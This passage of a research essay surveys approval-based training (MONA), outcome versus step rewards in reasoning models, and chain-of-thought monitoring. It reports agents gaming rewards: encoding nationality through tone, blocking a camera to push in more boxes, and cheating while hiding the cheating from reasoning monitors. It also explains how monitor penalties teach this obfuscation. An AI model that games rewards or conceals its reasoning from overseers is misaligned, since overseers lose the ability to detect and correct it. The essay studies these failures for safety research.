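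0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

MONA reached about 0.4 and ordinary training went well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise with either method. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants in gloomier terms and to base its decision on the tone. When the team changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply but the MONA agent's didn't. In one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. The researchers suspected that the model had learned in earlier training not to mention nationality.

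In the camera test, an agent pushes boxes into a hole in a small grid world. It earns 1 point per box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The team wanted the agent to push in one box, but the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data DeepMind released, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 percent of the time and MONA never did.

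| Test | Reward the agent trained on | Intended performance |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Higher with ordinary training | Higher with MONA, on separate tests |
| Loans | About 0.4 with MONA, much higher with ordinary training | Nationality affected decisions only with ordinary training |
| Camera | 2 for cheating, 1 for the intended behaviour, before a small penalty per move | 99.9% intended behaviour with MONA, 7.7% with ordinary training |

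Farquhar and colleagues report the coding results as training curves, so the direction is clearer than the size of the difference.

In a further camera experiment, the agent always cheated at the start, and training with MONA made it stop. This shows that MONA can do more than make an agent less likely to discover the cheat.

### Why the tests flatter the method

The negative tax in the table comes from tasks that the team designed to reward cheating. In the coding test, they told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored this strategy but ended up bidding honestly under both methods. MONA had no cheating to prevent, so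 the experiment couldn't show an advantage.

The loan test offers some evidence against Byrnes's most pessimistic prediction. The monitor scored summaries only on whether they mentioned nationality, so MONA never rewarded the agent for including the facts it would need to decide. The agent included them anyway. When Filan asked why, Lindner said it was probably because of the model's existing tendencies, and added that the applications contained only about five to ten relevant facts. A pretrained model can evidently do useful things that its overseer doesn't know how to reward, at least on a very easy task. The bolt question in an airplane project is much harder, because the habits a model picks up from human writing may not be enough for it to work out which question matters.

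### How far ahead the overseer may look

An overseer with good foresight makes a MONA agent more capable. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the total reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert would choose a move that leads to 5 points but, when shown another move, can see that she would go on to earn 7 after it. Training an agent on her judgment favours the better move, while training it to imitate her would not. Approval-based training can therefore produce an agent that outperforms its overseer, provided she can recognise good moves she wouldn't have thought of.

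Giving the overseer more foresight by letting her see outcomes can bring the cheating back. In the loan test, the team passed each summary to an unchanging copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as approval. The agent started cheating again by writing summaries whose tone swayed the copy's decision. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards that is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

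A developer has several choices between these extremes. An overseer could approve only steps that she could build on herself, which is very safe but very restrictive. She could approve steps that seem useful if the agent is the one continuing the task, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the best choice in many cases. Or she could ask a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This would let the agent use plans she wouldn't have understood, but some traders might spot a hidden way to cheat and bet that it will work without telling her.

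Filan argued that partial foresight is the most dangerous kind. If an agent proposes a strange company structure that will make money through fraud, an overseer will approve it when she correctly predicts the profit but can't see where it comes from. She won't reward the proposal if she doesn't foresee the profit, and she will reject it if she foresees the fraud. Lindner thought that a person who thinks the plan through is unlikely to predict the profit without seeing its source, though he agreed that this could happen with a prediction market.

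The size of each step raises a similar problem. Lindner suggested making steps as long as possible without giving the model time to do irreversible harm. For example, a developer might judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of its finished work after a day. Longer steps allow more inventive work, but they also let the agent cheat within a step, which MONA doesn't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues warned that for strongly superhuman systems the safe step might have to be very short. If so, the alignment tax rises with capability, as Byrnes expected, even if it doesn't become infinite.

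### What the follow-up measured

Lindner said in 2025 that the team had hoped to test MONA on realistic agents but hadn't managed to. When the project began, training language models over many steps worked poorly with any method. He expected this to have become easier by 2025, and thought a realistic task was necessary to learn how much performance MONA loses. He didn't claim that MONA could match ordinary training with a good reward, and he thought collecting approval would probably take more resources than the simpler training saves.

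Heath's follow-up, which is smaller than the original experiments, returns to the camera test and replaces the perfect overseer with two small models. One predicts whether an action will lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicts whether it will lead to cheating. The approval is the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer.

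Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, while the original agents had about a million, and concludes that most of the failures came from too little training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence that the imperfect overseer is safe, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block the camera first. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much MONA itself reduces performance.

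### When the loss is real

The performance lost to approval-based training depends on how good the strategies are that the overseer can't endorse in advance. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so an agent loses real playing strength if its overseer undervalues a brilliant move. In the loan test, any score above 0.4 came from using nationality, so MONA gave up only the gains from reward hacking.

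Filan doubted that the loss would be large even in Go. Lee Sedol and the commentators took move 37 seriously once they saw it, and Filan thought people could appreciate many of the other surprising moves by looking about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner was optimistic for a similar reason. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have come up with it, and he thought an agent trained on such judgments could become much better at research than he is. Neither argument helps much with Byrnes's airplane example, where the overseer lacks the context to recognise a good step.

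Approval-based training should therefore reduce performance only a little where good work is easy to recognise and results are easy to fake, and a lot where results are trustworthy and the best strategies look strange or depend on knowledge only the agent has. Farquhar and colleagues propose it for later systems whose cheating people might not detect. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because developers can still catch most reward hacking and correct the reward.

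A company may have trouble telling which kind of loss it is facing. In the coding experiment, separate tests showed that MONA's programs were better, but a company that had such tests could train on them directly and would have less need for MONA. A company without them would see only that the MONA agent earned a lower score, so the tax would look positive even if it was negative. It might discover the benefit much later, when the agent's programs caused fewer failures in use.

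## How rewards for correct answers overtook rewards for steps, 2024 to 2026

While the DeepMind team was testing approval-based training on simple tasks, other developers were getting large gains by giving a model problems with known answers and rewarding it for correct final answers, whatever reasoning it used. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) credits this method with taking language models from poor to near-perfect results within a year on competitions such as AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam in which every answer is a number. Process supervision, which had looked like the better method in 2023, played little part in the best-documented case.

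### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct mistakes in its chain of thought, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one wasn't working. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved about 12 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each.

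OpenAI didn't say what it had rewarded when training o1. The company had published the leading work on process supervision a year earlier, so an outsider could reasonably have guessed that o1's training scored individual steps. *o1 a technical primer*, which tries to reconstruct the method from public statements, concludes that o1 learned to search for solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search program. It also acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how o1 works.

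The announcement rules out one kind of process oversight. OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users, because it wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation. It could still have rewarded correct steps, such as correct algebra. A learned scoring function also remained useful after training. o1 got 83 percent of the AIME problems right by taking a vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent by using the scoring function to pick from 1,000, though OpenAI didn't say whether the function scored steps or whole solutions. So o1 is good evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning works, but almost no evidence on whether it is better to reward steps or answers.

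### The reward behind DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from a base model that had only learned to predict text. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. A program compared mathematical answers with an answer key or ran the model's code against tests. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0.

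The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training compared each one with the rest of its group:

adjustment = (reward − group average) / standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all 16 use the markers properly. The answer reward then averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right solution gets an adjustment of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every part of a solution gets the same adjustment, so if a right solution contains two sign errors that cancel, training reinforces the errors as strongly as the sound steps. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

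R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and reached 86.7 percent with a vote among several answers. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternatives, although nobody had rewarded those habits. In one algebra problem, it reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again.

Some of this ability may have come from the base model. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether a model needs to have seen o1-style reasoning, the team gave similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. It scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for its developers' own instruction-tuned version.

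The 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside in 2023 allow a rough comparison between R1-Zero and process supervision. Their process reward model got 78.2 percent right by choosing from many GPT-4 solutions, while R1-Zero got 95.9 percent with a single attempt. But DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base as R1-Zero, already got 90.2 percent, so most of the difference probably didn't come from how reasoning was rewarded. AIME is more informative because DeepSeek-V3 got only 39.2 percent there.

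These results favour Oliver Habryka, who had expected end-to-end reinforcement learning to drive progress, over Paul Christiano, who had expected it to add only a little. Christiano was more accurate in expecting models trained this way to keep writing steps that people could more or less follow.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

Guo and colleagues tried PRMs and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Third, a model trained against a PRM will learn to game it, so the developer has to keep retraining the PRM, which takes computing power and complicates the rest of the training. Guo and colleagues published no figures from these attempts, and wrote that the failure of the attempts doesn't show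 that PRMs can't work.

Steps are harder to define and judge in R1-Zero's solutions than in the tidy GPT-4 solutions of 2023. R1-Zero often takes a wrong approach and then backtracks. A grader who stopped at the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues did, would fail such a solution, even though recovering from mistakes is part of what makes the model good.

Models can game learned reward models whether those score steps or final answers. DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. It did use learned reward models to make R1 helpful and harmless, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, since longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) found that small models trained with open PRMs' scores as their only reward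 earned above 0.9 out of 1 while their accuracy stayed below 4 percent.

DeepSeek was therefore choosing between a learned grader and a program that checked answers against a key, whereas Lightman and colleagues had compared two learned graders. A PRM can be better than an ORM and still be worse than such a program, which is much harder to exploit. DeepSeek also agreed that PRMs are good at picking the best of several answers, which is what the 2023 experiment measured. The two results are compatible, but a company with an answer key had little reason to pay for step labels.

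### The price of readable reasoning

The description "trained on outcomes alone" fits R1-Zero better than R1, the model DeepSeek meant people to use, though people often apply it to R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began training with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. A separate reward model checked both the reasoning and the final answer for harmful content.

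The language reward made R1 perform slightly worse, so readability had a small positive alignment tax. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read, and did not cite oversight as a reason. The reward is a much weaker form of process oversight than checking each step, since a chain of thought can be in perfect English and still be wrong.

### Recovering step rewards from answers

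If answers were enough to train R1, perhaps step labels had never added much information beyond the answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a version of this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They assumed that a solution's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and that the learner is given only the totals. The learner then estimates the step rewards by choosing values whose sums best match those totals.

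Suppose a solver first sets up an equation or guesses, then checks the result or doesn't. An equation with a check earns 0.9 in total, an equation without a check earns 0.6, and a guess with a check earns 0.5. Checking therefore adds 0.3, and an equation is worth 0.4 more than a guess. A guess without a check must earn 0.2, even though no such solution appears in the data.

This works only if the data cover the relevant steps well enough, a condition called *concentrability*. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of how often a new model takes a step to how often the model that produced the data took it. If the new model takes a step in 20 percent of its solutions and the old one did so in 1 percent, the ratio for that step is 20. A low coefficient means the data contain plenty of examples of everything the new model does.

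Researchers had thought that outcome supervision needed a much stricter condition, good coverage of whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten independent choices, the ratio for each choice is 2, but the ratio for the whole solution is 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues proved that the ratio for steps is sufficient. With H steps per solution, a coefficient of C and n solutions in the data, the error in estimating a model's total reward grows no faster than

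H^(3/2) × √(C / n),

leaving out constants and a term for how many reward functions the learner considers. The authors concluded that if process supervision does work better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in the training algorithms rather than missing information in the outcomes.

"Little statistical loss" can still mean needing a lot of data. If solutions became ten times as long, a developer would need a thousand times as many solutions to keep this bound the same. The benefit also depends on different solutions passing through the same situations. With a language model, the situation is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never share a situation again. The ratio for the last step is then as large as the ratio for the whole solution, so the guarantee is very weak even though the theorem still holds.

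The same researchers considered a developer who can check answers and have the model finish a solution from any point. In that case, a good reward for a step is how much it changes the chance of success. A step that raises the chance from 30 to 50 percent earns 0.2, and a step that lowers it from 90 to 80 percent loses 0.1. Rewarding the chance of success after each step can mislead training, because the harmful step would earn 0.8 and the useful one only 0.5.

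All of this concerns capability, measured by how much reward a model earns. Developers can't use outcome data to find flaws in reasoning that don't affect the outcome, which are the flaws process supervision was supposed to catch. For example, step rewards inferred from final answers won't penalize two sign errors that cancel out.

### Step-checking as a by-product

Experiments also provide evidence that outcome training can produce a step checker. Uesato and colleagues had seen signs of this in their ORM in 2022. In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reported a deliberate attempt to produce it. A model reads someone else's solution, reasons about it, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward only for its prediction about the final answer.

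Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first wrong step. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, but it used an older base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, scored 87.9 with only a prompt to check the steps. A second version of the 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before labelling the steps, but only 0.7 when it labelled them straight away.

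The effect depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, quickly got better at predicting whether answers were right, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse. A version that had first been trained to imitate R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and kept those gains. The researchers suspect that the chat model found a way to spot wrong answers without locating the mistake. Someone who tracked only how well it judged answers would have missed the decline in its step-checking.

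The researchers also worked out when outcome rewards should teach step-checking. In simplified form,

information about the steps ≥ difficulty − error − looseness.

The left side is how much information the model's reasoning contains about which steps are correct. Difficulty is how uncertain the model is about the answer before it reasons, error reflects how often its final prediction is wrong, and looseness is how uncertain the answer remains once someone knows which steps are correct. Suppose the model starts with no idea whether the answer is right, so difficulty is 1 bit, and its final prediction is wrong 10 percent of the time, so error is 0.47 bits. If looseness is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps. If looseness is 0.6 bits, the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

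In mathematics, the steps nearly determine the answer. The link is weaker for agents, which may fail because they never looked something up rather than because any one step was wrong. On a test of finding an agent's first mistake, the two 4-billion-parameter models gained only 2.5 and 5.4 points. Agents can also cheat. If a coding agent passes a test by rewriting it, a checker rewarded for predicting whether the test passes would not be rewarded for marking that step as wrong.

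### Where step rewards still help

Step rewards are most likely to help a model that seldom reaches the right answer, since answer rewards then give it little to learn from. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on the primary-school problems in GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of a solution's steps whose calculations matched those in a human solution, so there was no learned PRM to game. On 45 of the problems, they measured whether the reasoning was valid, meaning free of contradictions and unsupported jumps.

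| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |

Step rewards beat answer rewards by ten points on correct answers, but the paper's figures show that they led to less valid reasoning, contrary to its summary. Only 10 of the 45 solutions from the model trained on steps alone were valid, compared with 18 from the model trained on answers. The model trained on steps had learned to write long solutions full of correct calculations that didn't fit together. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues had found that process supervision improved reasoning but left answer accuracy about the same.

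Adding a small reward for the final answer raised the number of valid solutions to 27 of 45, so a developer may want both kinds of reward. But a mix with 90 percent of the weight on answers got only 49.3 percent of the problems right, less than answer rewards alone. The experiment shows that a step reward can miss bad reasoning even when it scores every step accurately, but one tiny model and 45 graded solutions are too little evidence for a general rule about the right mix.

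Step scores also remain useful for choosing between finished attempts. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs and ORMs on tasks that require a model to combine tools such as web search and a calculator. The PRMs ranked a correct attempt first more often, by 19 percent for attempts from a base model and 11 percent for those from a model with further training. This extends the 2023 result beyond mathematics, but again nobody used the scores to train the model that made the attempts.

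A developer who wants step scores for this purpose may no longer need a special reward model. In the September 2026 experiments, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with no PRM training chose a correct solution from eight candidates 72.8 percent of the time, and 73.3 percent after outcome training. A PRM that the same researchers had trained on automatic step labels did so less often, 69.2 percent of the time.

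### Proofs bring back the grader

DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning ten months after releasing R1. Its researchers wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to check. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often rated proofs with obvious flaws as correct.

For DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians graded the first examples, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. But it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward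 by the checking model's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof writer had to assess its own work too, and it earned

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

For a proof that scores 0, the model receives a reward of 0.24 if its self-assessment acknowledges the failure and describes the faults accurately, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A sound proof correctly assessed as sound receives 1. The model therefore gets a small reward for acknowledging failure and a much larger one for fixing the proof. This depends on the verifier being right, because if it accepts a bad proof, the model is also rewarded for calling that proof perfect.

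The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. This took a lot of computing power, because the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and went through up to 16 rounds of revision. The team didn't train a matching model on answers alone, so it's unknown how much of the success came from grading proofs.

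DeepSeek had rejected PRMs partly because people would have to label too many steps and it would have to keep retraining the grader. For proofs, it accepted the retraining and alternated between improving the verifier and improving the model that writes proofs. In the last two rounds, it replaced the human graders with an automatic procedure. Its earlier objections were that PRMs took more work than checking answers against a key, and it had no answer key for proofs.

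This is process oversight in a limited sense. The verifier gives the finished proof a single score, without scoring each step or reading the thinking that led to it. In mathematics, the product a customer wants can itself be a piece of reasoning, so grading the product overlaps with grading the reasoning. A company that wants working software or a profitable trade doesn't have this incentive to pay for good reasoning.

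An easier method of checking may take over even for proofs. Proof assistants such as Lean can automatically verify every step of a proof if it is written in a formal language. Shao and colleagues mention Seed-Prover, which writes such proofs and also solved five of the six Olympiad problems.

### Was a safety benefit lost?

If a company adopts a method because of its negative alignment tax, it will also drop the method when something else performs better. DeepSeek said it gave up PRMs because of problems with labelling, reward hacking and the computation required. It worried about reward hacking as a threat to performance, and didn't mention any loss of oversight. When grading reasoning became useful again, DeepSeek went back to it, also for performance.

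It is harder to say whether dropping process supervision made models less safe. The strongest evidence that it did is that models trained on answers wrote invalid proofs and overrated them, and that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. A human grader would probably have marked down steps she couldn't follow. But the experiments of 2022 and 2023 had not shown that process supervision would prevent such problems in a model this capable. The very small model that Palandye and colleagues trained on steps alone also reasoned worse than the one they trained on answers.

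Other safety results varied widely between reasoning models. On difficult requests designed to get around its safety training, an early version of o1 gave safe responses 93 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI credits the improvement to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. On DeepSeek's own test of such requests, R1 gave unsafe responses 86 percent of the time without an external filter, compared with 36 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The two companies used different tests, but the results suggest that the rest of a model's safety training matters a great deal, however the developer rewards its reasoning. Both tests also concern misuse, which was not the main focus of process supervision.

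Ought and Uesato and colleagues had hoped that process supervision would give models less to gain from cheating. Nobody had established this by the time answer rewards took over, so companies had no known safety benefit to lose, but they did lose much of their commercial reason to find out. A proper test would train two copies of the same capable model, rewarding one for its steps and the other for its answers, on tasks where cheating can increase the reward, and then compare how often they cheat. None of the comparisons between 2022 and 2026 described here did that.

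## Reading a model's reasoning without rewarding it, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to get more answers right, but the training also produced long written reasoning that overseers could use, with doubts, false starts and corrections that no grader had taught the model to tidy up. In 2022, Tamera Lanham had proposed reading such text for signs of trouble. By 2025 there was much more of it to read, and researchers called the practice *chain-of-thought monitoring*. Monitoring doesn't train the model, so nobody claims a negative alignment tax for it. People disagree about how much capability developers should give up to keep the reasoning readable, and about whether it will stay readable as models improve.

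### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, a design that passes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation has more steps that depend on one another than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back before continuing. If one pass can handle 50 such steps, a problem with 500 takes at least ten passes, with an intermediate result written between each pass and the next.

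Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, treat a model's written reasoning as its working memory. They expect AI systems that could do serious harm to depend on it, because the harm would probably take sophisticated planning. The argument doesn't cover plans simple enough to work out in a single pass, without written steps. It also doesn't guarantee that the text means what a reader thinks it means. Anthropic's tests in 2023 had already found models ignoring their own stated reasoning.

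Still, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor could catch reward hacking far better by reading a model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o didn't need the foresight that approval-based training demands of an overseer, because o3-mini often wrote that it was going to cheat.

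### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues trained an agent against a monitor that could spot cheating, penalizing the agent whenever the monitor raised an alarm. A little of this training made the agent both more capable and better behaved. With more training, the agent still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

For example, suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Cheating always passes, while honest work passes 40 percent of the time. Without a monitor, cheating earns 1 point whether or not the agent writes about it, and honest work earns 0.4 points on average. The developer then subtracts 1 point whenever the agent writes about cheating.

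| Behaviour | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Cheating silently, without mentioning it in the reasoning, still earns the agent the most reward, while cheating openly now earns the least. At first the agent may do more honest work, because it rarely cheats silently and training has little silent cheating to reinforce. As training continues, silent cheating becomes more common because of its higher reward. The monitor raises fewer alarms throughout, so the developer can't tell from the alarms when the improvement stopped being real.

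Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a *monitorability tax*, which means forgoing whatever they could have gained by training on the model's reasoning. Their own result from mild training suggests that this is a real loss, because the method works for a while. Developers would forgo it because nobody knows how to tell when it has stopped working.

Besides keeping the reasoning out of the reward, developers can give up some capability elsewhere to keep the reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider the effect on monitorability whenever they decide how to design or train a model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, gives the example of a new algorithm that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder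 to read. A company might decide not to use it.

In the brief, the Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that future research could favour process supervision even if it makes monitoring less reliable. A company choosing between the two would need to know how much each contributes to safety, and nobody has made that comparison.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes one of the company's own training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

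Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The change in the total number of shortcuts depends on what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model mentioned about 89 in its reasoning and left out about 11. After the penalty, it would have mentioned about 35 and left out about 20. The total would have dropped by almost half, but the number left out of the reasoning would have nearly doubled.

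If the figures are shares of all the model's attempts, the result is worse, because unmentioned shortcuts would have risen by about 25 in every 100 attempts. Total shortcuts would have fallen only if the model had openly taken them in more than 41 of every 100 attempts to begin with. On either reading, the penalty hid some of the misbehaviour. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

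OpenAI has also graded reasoning by accident, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well it could monitor the models. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have justified. So grading reasoning doesn't automatically make models harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues' results suggest that the damage depends partly on how strongly and for how long training puts pressure on the reasoning text.

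### Why grading steps had looked safer

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding steps people approve of should give models reasoning that people can follow and trust. But in Google's run, pressure on the reasoning made it a worse guide to what the model did. Differences between the two cases explain much of the contrast.

A step in an algebra solution is part of the work. If a solver writes 5x = 6x − 7 where the last term should be −14, a grader can find the mistake from the solution alone. If the solver leaves the step out, the solution has a gap. But when a coding agent writes that it will change a test, the sentence only describes an action that happens outside the text. The agent can leave out the sentence and still change the test, and the remaining text may have no noticeable gap.

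GPT-4, which wrote the solutions in 2023, also could not adapt to the scores, because Lightman and colleagues never trained it on them. Google applied its penalty during training, so the model had many chances to learn which sentences lowered its score. The 2023 graders marked whether each step was correct, while Google's penalty discouraged one kind of content.

Google's figures therefore count against extending the safety argument for step grading from mathematics to agents, where Ought and others had most wanted it to apply. The extension assumed that a model whose reasoning looks good will also behave well, but in Google's run the reasoning improved much more than the behaviour did. The figures are not evidence that step grading fails in mathematics.

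An obvious remedy is to penalise shortcuts only when they show up in a model's actions or answers. That leaves the text free of direct pressure, but it may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that training on outputs alone can also make the reasoning less revealing, for two reasons:

- A model that learns to give safe-looking answers may carry the habit over into its reasoning.
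- The model writes its reasoning before its answer, and safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely. When the answer earns a reward, training strengthens the reasoning that led to it.

The researchers changed the training to counter each effect, which improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. This is the closest result to a negative tax in the work on monitoring, although the comparison is with training that penalises bad outputs, which has a flaw to fix.

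### Early measurements were reassuring

Developers need to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored before they can judge what to give up for it. OpenAI built a set of tests for this in December 2025, and Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). In one kind of test, the researchers change something in the model's instructions that affects its answer, then check whether a monitor can detect the influence from the model's reasoning.

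Their score multiplies the share of cases with the property in question that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90 percent of bad cases and clears 80 percent of harmless ones scores

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A monitor that always raises an alarm catches every problem but never clears a harmless case, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Multiplying the two rates stops a developer from getting a high score just by making the monitor raise alarms more readily.

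OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not noticeably reduce monitorability. The December study also described how a company could pay the monitorability tax in money, by running a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a large one that thinks briefly. The two can be equally capable, and the smaller one is easier to monitor because it writes more down, but it uses more computing power in total.

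In an invented example, the large model costs 4 units per thousand words and needs a thousand words to solve a problem, while a smaller model costs 1 unit per thousand words but needs six thousand. A developer who uses the smaller model pays 6 units instead of 4 for the same result. That is a tax of 50 percent, far above the 10 percent that already worried Jan Leike. A company might pay this tax for a few high-risk uses but not for an ordinary chatbot.

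*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that rewarding models for correct answers can make their reasoning more monitorable as a side effect, probably because the training narrows the model to fewer, more predictable patterns of reasoning. But allowing longer texts during training could reduce this benefit even while it improved performance, and training on very hard problems barely improved monitorability. In testing, reasoning was consistently less monitorable on harder problems. These limits matter because companies want long reasoning on hard problems.

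In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* examined whether a model could disguise its reasoning if it tried. It describes more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The 13 reasoning models tested followed the instruction in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of cases, a measure the paper calls *controllability*. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction but continued to do so.

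Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but every model had less control as its reasoning got longer. In one small open model, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI called the low scores good news but said it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low. It began reporting controllability for each new model as an early warning.

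Following a user's instruction about lowercase letters only loosely resembles hiding a plan. A model with a strong reason to conceal something might do so better than these scores suggest, or a specific thought might be harder to suppress than a capital letter. The study can show a change from one model to the next, but its absolute scores are weak evidence of how many real deceptions a monitor would miss.

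### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Within six months, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged in its safety documentation that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a dispute about the cause. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI used a new technique to improve the model's performance, and that this may have made the model's thoughts less transparent.

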